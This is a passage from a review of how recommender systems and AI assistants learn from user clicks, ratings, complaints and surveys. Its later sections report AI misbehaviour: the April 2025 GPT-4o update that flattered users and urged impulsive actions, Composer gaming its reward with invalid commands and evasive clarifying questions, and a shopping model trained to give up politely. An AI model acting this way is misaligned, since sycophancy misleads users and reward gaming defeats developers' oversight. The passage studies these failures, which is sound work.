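On Facebook, ranking by what users said they wanted would have reduced the advantage of their own group, whereas on Twitter it reduced how much users saw from the other political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically. Few people say they want to see less of their friends of another race, but many readily say they don't want tweets from the other party. Getting people to deliberate can remove a bias they would reject on reflection, but not one they endorse.

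The two studies also covered different posts. The Facebook posts came from friends, and many were probably about everyday life. The Twitter audit covered tweets from any account in the feed. Political tweets from the other political side were often attacks, so some participants may have been rejecting the hostility rather than the politics.

People also admit to political preferences more easily than to racial ones, so some Facebook users may have hidden a preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues think this is unlikely, because none of the 50 participants they asked guessed that the study was about race. To hide such a preference, a user would also have had to keep track of her ratings for each group across dozens of posts.

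Replacing clicks with survey answers therefore may not make a feed less one-sided. It will bring the feed closer to what people say they want, but in politics that may still fall short of their considered interests. For example, someone who believes she ought to hear opposing arguments may still say no whenever a survey asks if she wants to see a tweet that makes one.

### What people choose in advance, and after a break

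Participants in both audits judged posts moments after seeing them. Researchers can also compare what people plan to watch with what they later watch. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) did this in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, using four months of records from an online DVD rental service whose customers ordered films in advance and returned them when they liked. Customers took longer to return documentaries and other films they felt they should watch than to return action films and others they simply wanted to watch.

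In DVD rental records, customers who rented a worthier film, such as a documentary, before a more tempting one were more likely to return the two in the opposite order. The effect was small, about one percentage point above a 12% chance of reversal, and customers kept worthier films for less time as they gained experience. A rental queue records plans as well as viewing, but a feed that plays the next video immediately records only what appeals at that moment. The DVD records can't show which choice served customers better, since a tired person may be right to put off a documentary.

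Experiments that pay people to leave social media come closer to measuring whether using it is good for them. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment that paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to do this, which economists would normally take as a measure of what Facebook was worth to them. Yet those who left reported slightly higher well-being (about 0.09 standard deviations) and spent more time with family and friends, though they knew less about the news. After the payments ended, they used Facebook less than the comparison group did and wanted less money to leave it again.

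A larger experiment before the 2020 election found smaller benefits from deactivation. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) report that emotional state improved by about 0.06 standard deviations for people who deactivated Facebook and 0.04 for those who deactivated Instagram. Participants in such experiments know that they have left, which may affect their answers. People who would demand a very high price to leave also don't take part, and they may benefit most from staying.

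In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song gave some smartphone users an app for setting their own time limits. Participants earned nothing by setting limits, but many did, and their social media use fell by roughly a sixth. Another group was paid to use social media less and still used it less after the payments stopped, which suggests that habit plays a part. The researchers estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use. This figure depends on their economic model, but the fact that many people set limits is direct evidence that some spend longer on these apps than they want to.

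People may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found that college students wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok while their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave together. A student's continued use shows that she prefers being on TikTok to being the only one off it, but usage logs don't show whether she is glad that TikTok exists.

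### What platforms' own tests show

Companies can run much longer experiments than outside researchers, and they care whether people come back as well as how long they stay. Several platforms at a workshop described by Cunningham and colleagues had kept random groups of users on chronological feeds. These users spent less time on the platform and were less likely to return, even after months or years. In public tests from 2020, mostly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months.

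These tests compare a chronological feed with a platform's full ranking system, which uses quality measures and other rules as well as predicted engagement. The chronological feeds in the 2020 tests showed more content from untrustworthy sources, 70% more on Facebook and 20% more on Instagram. People may have used these feeds less partly because the content was worse, so the tests don't show how much predicted engagement alone affects use.

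Quality measures are scores that are the same for every viewer, such as a rating of how informative a post is or how much it resembles clickbait. Many workshop participants reported that posts with high predicted engagement often scored badly on these measures, especially posts about politics or health. Giving weight to quality therefore tends to reduce engagement at first, but two public examples suggest that the effect can later reverse.

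| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality measures for a random group | About 0.4% more posts seen after one month | Less activity than other users after two years |

Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In both cases, a company that relied on early engagement would have chosen the version that people ended up using less.

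Several platforms also reported that at least one of their models of survey answers was associated with long-term retention, although other surveys were not. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this. Survey answers depend heavily on the wording of the question. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so the answers don't separate decent posts from excellent ones. People also answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the second question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation, which would mean that the survey was not designed only to find out what users want.

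Workshop participants also agreed that some kinds of engagement predict retention better than others. Long comments tend to be better predictors than short ones, and saving a post or following its author tends to be a better predictor than a passing click. This fits Agan and colleagues' argument that careful actions reveal more about what people want than automatic ones do.

Users could correct a feed themselves, but few use the controls. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. One platform increased the use of a control up to tenfold by making it easier to find or prompting people to use it, so low use doesn't always mean that people are satisfied with their feed.

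Complaints are rare, but they can improve the feed even for users who never complain. Facebook trained a model on signals such as clicks on the "X" that hides a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. When Facebook added these predictions to the ranking, a measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3% and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. Organised groups can abuse such signals by reporting or blocking accounts they oppose, so some platforms limit the weight they give these signals.

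Retention is an imperfect measure of benefit, since people also come back out of habit or because their friends are there. Companies could check it against surveys of satisfaction and well-being, but ranking changes rarely change the results enough to detect. Effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Feeds could still affect these outcomes, since each test changes only part of the ranking, for some users, and leaves what other people post unchanged. Much of the public evidence comes from leaked documents or companies' own statements, so it may not be typical.

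### Changing feeds without the platform's help

Outside researchers can test rankings that no company has offered to try. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used a browser extension to change what people saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The trial ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election in the United States, and its main sample was 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the platforms' usual ranking or to one of five alternatives:

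- One moved up posts and comments with qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- One did the same and also moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content.
- One replaced some political posts with others that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected members of both parties to value.
- One added news from credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to the user's interests.

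Taken together, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties' supporters by 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 points, which would undo around two and a half years of the gap's long-term growth in the United States. The effect was barely statistically significant and was one of ten main outcomes, so chance could have produced it. An earlier browser-extension experiment on X found a similar reduction of 2.1 points, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

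Stray and colleagues chose the rankings to improve relations between political groups rather than to satisfy each user, so the trial also shows how measures of what users want change when a feed is ranked for another purpose.

| Measure | Effect of the five rankings together |
|---|---|
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
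| Index of reported experiences on the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Well-being | No clear effect |

Time on X rose, so a ranking designed for a social aim doesn't always reduce engagement. But people reported slightly worse experiences, such as fewer meaningful connections or more content that affected them badly. The index of these experiences combines all three platforms, so it doesn't show whether people enjoyed X less while using it more. The rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes accounted for most of the decline in reported experiences.

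The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that the rankings needed more testing with users beforehand, or that news about the other side is depressing even if it reduces hostility. A user might accept a less pleasant feed to understand her opponents, but the researchers didn't ask whether participants would.

The extension also placed a survey question in people's feeds about once a week. One version asked whether reading the platform that day had made them angry, sad or disgusted. The experiment found no significant effect on the answers to any of the questions. Few people answered, so the results don't rule out small effects, and learning from in-feed surveys is hard even with thousands of participants.

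The extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on phones. Of the 17,095 volunteers who installed it, only 3,739 completed the final survey, though the researchers found no sign that the rankings affected who dropped out. The extension also changed only the volunteers' feeds, so writers and politicians had no reason to change what they posted. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts these rankings for everyone, and is building tools that would let users of Bluesky, a smaller social network, choose such feeds.

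### Recommending jobs

A poor job recommendation can do more harm than waste a minute, and applying for a job takes more effort than clicking a link. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with France's public employment service to test several ways of recommending vacancies. They emailed job seekers in one region a link to ten vacancies and randomly varied the algorithm that chose them. The first experiment, in March 2022, had 18,947 participants, and the second, in June 2023, had 30,973.

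One algorithm matched vacancies to what job seekers had told the service about themselves and the work they wanted, including their occupation, skills, location and minimum wage. Another used data on which people had been hired for which jobs. On average, the vacancy that the second algorithm ranked first came 2,027th in the first algorithm's ranking.

In the first experiment, the ranking by stated criteria did worst in both behaviour and ratings. People clicked on 4.2% of its vacancies and applied for 0.45%. They also gave its vacancies the lowest ratings out of ten. A mixture of the two methods did best on clicks and ratings. It took the half of the candidate vacancies that the hiring model ranked highest and sorted them by the stated criteria.

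This is weaker evidence against stated preferences than it appears, because the employment service, not the job seekers, decided how much each criterion counted. Occupation and skills each made up about a third of the score, the minimum wage under 7% and the type of contract 0.3%. Someone who mainly wanted a permanent contract would have received a poor ranking even if she had described her wishes perfectly.

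For the second experiment, the researchers built an algorithm that predicted which vacancies people would apply for, and another that combined these predictions with stated criteria and hiring data. Both drew about twice as many applications as the ranking by stated criteria. But an application shows only that someone thought a job worth trying for, and not how much she stood to gain. In the researchers' model, the value of showing her a vacancy is proportional to

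*p* × −log(1 − *a*)

where *a* is the chance that she applies and *p* is the chance that she gets the job if she does. Suppose she has a 1% chance of applying for one vacancy and a 2% chance of getting it if she applies. For a second vacancy the figures are 0.7% and 6%. A ranking by applications puts the first one on top, but the second is worth about twice as much to her.

By this standard, the combined algorithm came close to the best possible ranking, and the one based only on applications did nearly as well. Behaviour is a fairly good guide here, probably because applying takes effort and people consider their chances first. The result depends on the model, which assumes that job seekers know how likely they are to be hired and apply whenever the expected gain outweighs the effort.

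The experiments produced too few hires to test the ranking of the algorithms directly. The first led to only three hires, and in the second, the algorithm that ranked jobs by stated criteria led to about 0.4 hires per thousand recommendations. Every participant received recommendations, so the experiments can compare algorithms but can't show whether any of them helped people find work.

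## Feedback collected from users of deployed assistants

Developers can learn from users' ratings, complaints and edits, and from how much people use the assistant. In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave users' ratings more influence, but had to withdraw it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes training such models on example answers and then by reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight on each signal matters as much as it does in a feed's ranking formula.

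The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback gives them 5 and 9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 7.4 to 6.6. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, even though the individual scores are the same.

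The new model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some staff who tested it by talking to it thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished releasing the model on Friday, April 25. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

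In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, may each have contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Its account doesn't include a comparison with the same model trained without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much that signal contributed.

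The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning.

### Return visits and the decision to launch

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at the company. Engineers had built many candidates for the update and tested the best few on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were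 more likely to return to it daily.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. Three employees said that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, favourable measurements outweighed it.

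HH also raised daily returns, so this measure did not reveal a problem, even though return visits are often a better guide to benefit than viewing time is on feeds. Someone can return to a flattering assistant every day for weeks before its advice has visible consequences. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have contributed, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but either way heavy use was poor evidence that ChatGPT was doing people good.

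Users who had not been in the test began complaining as soon as OpenAI released HH to everyone. One of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. People who propose a bad idea on purpose know that the praise is undeserved, but someone who believes in her idea doesn't have that knowledge to rely on and may well give the same praise a thumbs-up.

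The rollback did not remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and those updates included the March version that OpenAI restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, and that three of those people died. These cases show how serious the stakes can be, but not how much training on user feedback contributed.

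OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". The statement didn't explain how OpenAI would measure long-term satisfaction. The company also promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even if A/B tests looked good.

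Later in 2025, OpenAI described its aim to the Times as "healthy engagement". A spokesperson said that the company wants to help users reach their goals, and that it also tracks whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. GPT-5, which became the default model that August, was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees in a message that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's revised Model Spec of October 2026 criticises optimising for immediate approval, but it covers how models should behave, not how much weight each training signal gets.

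### Ratings of conversations that could mislead users

The GPT-4o case shows only what happened to one model. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how users rate misleading conversations in general in *Who's in Charge?*, using data from Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions conflict with her values. Measuring this is close to measuring whether a conversation moved her away from her considered interests.

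One conversation rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers measured disempowerment potential instead, meaning the risk that a conversation would have such an effect. They looked for three forms:

- Reality distortion potential arises when the assistant could give the user false beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe.
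- Value judgment distortion potential arises when the user leaves moral judgments to the assistant. Occasionally asking its opinion is mild, and trusting only its ethical guidance is severe.
- Action distortion potential arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values. Asking whether to send a message now is mild, and handing over many decisions across her life is severe.

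The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a check, over 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since it allows a mild case to be rated moderate.

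Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 a day. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared each group's share of thumbs-up ratings with that of the whole sample. They also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

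| Form of distortion | Thumbs-up rate when there was moderate or severe potential | Thumbs-up rate when there were signs that it had occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment | Above average | Well below average |
| Action | Above average | Well below average |

Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then came back to say that the words were not really theirs or that they should have trusted their intuition. These users gave low ratings, which suggests that ratings can reflect a message's consequences once users have seen them. But the researchers identified many of these cases by the users' expressions of regret, so the low ratings are unsurprising. The group also excludes people who regretted a message but never returned to the conversation.

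Users who formed false beliefs mostly didn't discover the mistake. Those who had adopted a conspiracy theory and acted on it usually still believed it, and some thanked Claude for opening their eyes. A thumbs-up from such a user reflects sincere satisfaction, and asking again a week later might not change the answer.

The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious assistant. Some users may also have had good reasons to let Claude decide. The high ratings are consistent with laboratory evidence that people like sycophantic advice, but don't prove that users preferred these conversations because of the distortion.

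Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, had Claude answer each one 32 times, and selected the answers the reward model scored highest. Selecting answers this way did not substantially change the share that were disempowering. The reward model was therefore safer than users' raw ratings would suggest, but it gave little protection against disempowering answers.

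### Who leaves a rating

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say in *DRIFT* that only 1–3% of users rate anything, and that those who do often have extreme opinions. Their ratings can misrepresent what other users think. Suppose 1,000 people use a flattering assistant, and 400 like it while 600 do not. If 3% of those who like it press thumbs-up and 1% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer sees 12 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, which suggests an approval rate of 67% when the true rate is 40%.

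An A/B test removes this problem if people respond at the same rates to both versions, because the version that more people like still scores higher. It can fail if a new version changes who responds. In the example, an even more flattering version might please only 300 people but lead 5% of them to rate it positively. If 1% of the other 700 pressed thumbs-down, it would get 15 positive ratings and 7 negative ones. Its approval rate would be 68%, higher than that of the version that more people liked.

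The people who leave ratings can also change over time. In Sharma and colleagues' data, the share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose during 2025, particularly from about June. Users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters. Alternatively, because better models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people may have had ordinary failures to report, which would raise the share of personal conversations among the ratings even if they were no more common overall. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart. A developer who trains on each month's ratings could therefore change the assistant because different people are rating it.

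### Learning from the user's next message

Users who never press a feedback button may still complain in their messages. Using these complaints for training usually requires a second model to label each message or write a corrected answer. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without this second model. A language model can often identify what was wrong with its answer after reading the complaint, so they train it to answer as if it had read the complaint beforehand.

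The method works on one exchange at a time:

1. Take the conversation so far, *x*, the assistant's answer, *y*, and the user's next message, *o*.
2. Compute the probability that the model gave to each token of *y* when it had seen only *x*.
3. Add *o* to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance. Compute the probability of each token of the same answer again.
4. Raise the probability of tokens that became more likely and lower that of tokens that became less likely.

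The size of each change depends on the token's advantage:

advantage of token *i* = log [ P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, earlier tokens) / P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, earlier tokens) ]

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she asked for YES or NO only. The probabilities below are invented to show the calculation.

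| Token | Probability without the complaint | Probability with it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.90 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| , | 0.70 | 0.05 | −2.64 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 |

Training penalises the comma after YES most, because a model given the user's complaint would have stopped after YES. It penalises the word "water" less, because the sentence has to continue after the comma. After training on many such cases, the model should be more likely to stop after one word when a user asks for one word. A thumbs-down on the same answer would not have shown which part was wrong, and might have taught the model to avoid YES.

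Kleine Buening and colleagues trained small open models on 14,000 real ChatGPT conversations from a collection selected for signs of feedback. They then repeated the training with 14,000 conversations picked at random. The table gives the scores of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Test | Before | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
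| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Difficult maths and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but consistent for the selected conversations, and the method used no ratings or reward model. A 4-billion-parameter model gained 8.2 points on general requests and lost 1.2 points on maths and coding. The method probably works better when the model is good at understanding complaints.

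It can also adapt a model to one person. In a simulation with a user who liked short, casual summaries, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. Another language model played this user and judged the results, so adapting to real people, who are less consistent, would probably take longer.

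The method cannot distinguish justified complaints from unjustified ones. If a user objects to an accurate warning, a model with the objection in its context may be less likely to give the warning, and training will make that change permanent. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that users could push a model towards unsafe or misleading answers in this way. They suggest adding principles to the prompt in step 3 to guide how the model interprets feedback, but did not test this.

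### How much these messages add

Researchers disagree about whether users' complaints help. In 2025, Liu and colleagues had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not. A reward model gave higher scores to the rewrites made without the complaint, which suggested that complaints were too noisy to be useful.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues instead suspected that the judge was at fault. They inserted errors into good answers, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without a simulated complaint that explained the error. A large model fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it. A small model fixed 77.9% with it and 42.7% without it. Telling the models only that something was wrong increased the share of errors fixed by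 3 to 10 percentage points.

The researchers used a strong language model as a judge to compare the large model's two rewrites. It chose the rewrite made without the complaint 37.8% of the time and the one made with it 27.2% of the time, with ties in the rest. Even when only the rewrite made with the complaint had fixed the error, the judge chose it just 54.6% of the time. It seems to have favoured improvements in style over corrections of substance. Other studies that score feedback with AI judges may therefore underestimate its value.

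The evidence from real complaints is weaker. The large model addressed 89% of them when it could read the complaint and 70% when it could not, but success was defined as doing what the user asked for in the complaint, which is easier for a model that has read it. Human checkers also often disagreed with the automatic verdicts on these cases. The study tested rewriting and not training, so it shows that complaints contain useful information, but not that a model trained on them will learn the right lesson.

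Wang and colleagues trained a model on users' complaints. An automatic classifier had found dissatisfaction in 12% of about 89,000 conversations and satisfaction in only 5%. Their method pairs each answer that displeased the user with a new one written by the model, and treats the new answer as the better of the two. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 37.7% to 46.6%. After adjusting for answer length, the rise was only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably account for much of the improvement. The model also improved by about 3 points on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests.

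Feedback is hard to learn from partly because one message can ask for several things. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, give the example of a message that combines a factual correction, a length limit, a request for a kitchen analogy and a request for an unrelated poem. They sort the parts by whether every good answer to the original question would have to satisfy them. The correction and the length limit pass this test, so the model learns them as default behaviour. The analogy is optional, and a second component learns when such extras are suitable. The model learns nothing about the original answer from the request for a poem. This should prevent one user's taste for kitchen analogies from affecting everyone's answers, provided that the model sorts the parts correctly.

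### Users who give up politely

Many dissatisfied users don't complain; they thank the assistant and leave, or move on to something else. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that their method mostly ignores unrelated follow-up messages but sometimes treats a change of subject as weak evidence that the answer was good. If the user changed the subject because she had given up, training would slightly reinforce an answer that didn't help her.

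In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested how much damage such mistakes can do. A small language model shopped for simulated users in an online store, and each night it trained on the attempts that a separate model had judged successful. The judge saw the user's request and reaction, but not what the shopping model had bought. In one case, a user wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The model bought nothing, the user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks.

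Kongsilp ran this setup five times. In three of the runs, the judge accepted one to three cases on the first night where the model had politely given up. By the next day the model had almost stopped buying anything, and it never recovered. The other two runs did nearly as well as a model trained on the true outcomes.

A revised judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result, and ignored the reaction if not. It mistook 1.0% of cases in which users gave up or complained politely for success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier judge. For two weeks, four of five runs using the revised judge came close to the results of training on true outcomes. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four runs had lost most of their gains. Accepting only clear feedback may therefore leave a developer with too little to learn from.

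Even reading users' reactions perfectly doesn't help when they don't know what happened. In a second test, the model handled customer service requests, and customers could not see whether it had really changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, but in 80% of the attempts it accepted, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. Lang and colleagues analysed this problem of hidden errors in theory, and the users in this test did not intend to reward the model for hiding anything.

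Kongsilp designed the shoppers' behaviour, so the study can't show how often real people give up politely. The models were also tiny by current standards and trained on very few examples each night. Three bad examples would not ruin the model of a company with millions of conversations, but if users politely gave up in a steady share of those conversations, collecting more data would not remove the error.

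### Mouse movements and gaze

Developers could record how users read instead of relying on what they write. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) had 59 online workers question language models about topics of their choice while software recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In about half the tasks, workers compared two answers side by side.

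Models that used only the text correctly predicted which answer a worker would prefer about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Adding features such as reading time and how far down the worker had read raised this to 64%. Mouse data contributed more than gaze data, mainly because people have to move the mouse to scroll through long answers. Gaze was more useful for short answers, which people can read without touching the mouse.

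The 64% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the most useful features using the full dataset and then tested how well those features predicted parts of it. The workers also knew they had to judge every answer before continuing, so they may have read more carefully than ordinary users do. Someone may linger on a paragraph because it is interesting or because it makes no sense.

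These signals also can't correct errors in ratings. Chang and colleagues trained their model to predict the preference a worker expressed on the spot, so if workers prefer flattering answers, accurate mouse data will only help a developer produce more of them. Developers could collect mouse data from nearly everyone without interrupting them, but participants in PRISM-X were much less comfortable with passive collection than with giving feedback deliberately.

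### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Cursor trains its code-completion model, Tab, on which suggestions programmers accept or reject. According to ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale*, the aim is to show a suggestion only if the programmer's chance of accepting it is above a set threshold. Cursor can release a new version and collect data on it within two hours, so the model learns from reactions to its own recent suggestions.

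A simple reward can produce such a threshold. Suppose the developer wants suggestions only when the chance of acceptance, *p*, is above 25%. The model could get 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. Its expected reward for making a suggestion is then

0.75 × *p* − 0.25 × (1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. The model therefore learns when to stay silent as well as what to suggest.

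Cursor reports that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, but were interrupted less often. That is a smaller benefit than you would expect from the acceptance rate alone.

Accepting a suggestion doesn't show that the code works, and a programmer may rewrite it a minute later. Cursor uses signals that arrive somewhat later to train Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

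Composer also found ways to earn rewards without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting such commands as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was never penalised for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes appropriate, so no single conversation would have revealed the problem. Cursor noticed only because it was monitoring how often the model edited code, and then changed the reward.

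## Statistical methods for combining behaviour, surveys and ratings

Cursor's experience with Composer shows that several kinds of data together can reveal errors that would go unnoticed with only one kind, but someone has to decide how to combine them. Methods range from adding up scores to modelling why each signal occurs.

### Adding predicted survey answers to the ranking

Feed platforms mostly add up scores, and predicted survey answers enter the weighted sum alongside predicted behaviour. Suppose a platform asks whether a post was worth the user's time, and ranks posts by

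score = predicted engagement + *w* × predicted chance of "yes"

The table uses invented values.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Predicted chance of "yes" | Score if *w* = 0.2 | Score if *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heated argument | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Long article | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.58 |

The article moves to the top once *w* exceeds 0.4, which is the gap in engagement (0.08) divided by the gap in survey answers (0.20).

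The survey answers don't show what *w* should be. Platforms typically choose such weights through A/B tests, according to *CTRL-Rec* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2025), which proposes letting users steer a feed with written requests. The chosen weight then depends on what the test counts as success. If the platform wants more time spent, it will give the survey weight only where doing so increases time spent, and the survey becomes another predictor of engagement. If it wants retention, it may give the survey more weight, since some platforms have found survey models that are associated with higher retention. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* points out that teams of people choose and evaluate these objectives, so how those teams work strongly affects what users see.

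The effect of *w* also depends on how accurate the predictions are. A well-calibrated model with little information about an item will predict something close to the average answer. If it predicted 0.48 for the argument and 0.52 for the article, *w* would have to exceed 2 for the article to rank first. If predicted and actual answers correlate at only about 0.2, as on one platform, a standard regression model's predictions vary only a fifth as much as the answers do, so a weight that seems large may change the ranking very little.

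Non-response can do more damage, because it can give the wrong post the higher survey score. Suppose 200 heavy users and 800 light users read the argument, and 80% of the heavy users and 30% of the light users found it worth their time, or 40% overall. One in five heavy users answers the survey, but only one in forty light users does. The platform therefore gets 40 answers from heavy users and 20 from light users, and 38 of the 60 (63%) say "yes". If 60% of both groups found the article worth their time, the argument scores higher on both engagement and the survey, and giving the survey more weight increases its lead.

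Statisticians usually correct for this by weighting each answer by the inverse of its group's response rate. Here each heavy user's answer would count 5 times and each light user's 40 times, which brings the estimate back to 40%. Predicting answers separately for heavy and light users with a model would also avoid the error. Neither approach works if the decision to answer depends on the opinion itself. If the argument annoys some readers so much that they close the app before the question appears, their opinions are missing from both groups, and the remaining answers don't show how many people left.

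### Treating value as something nobody observes

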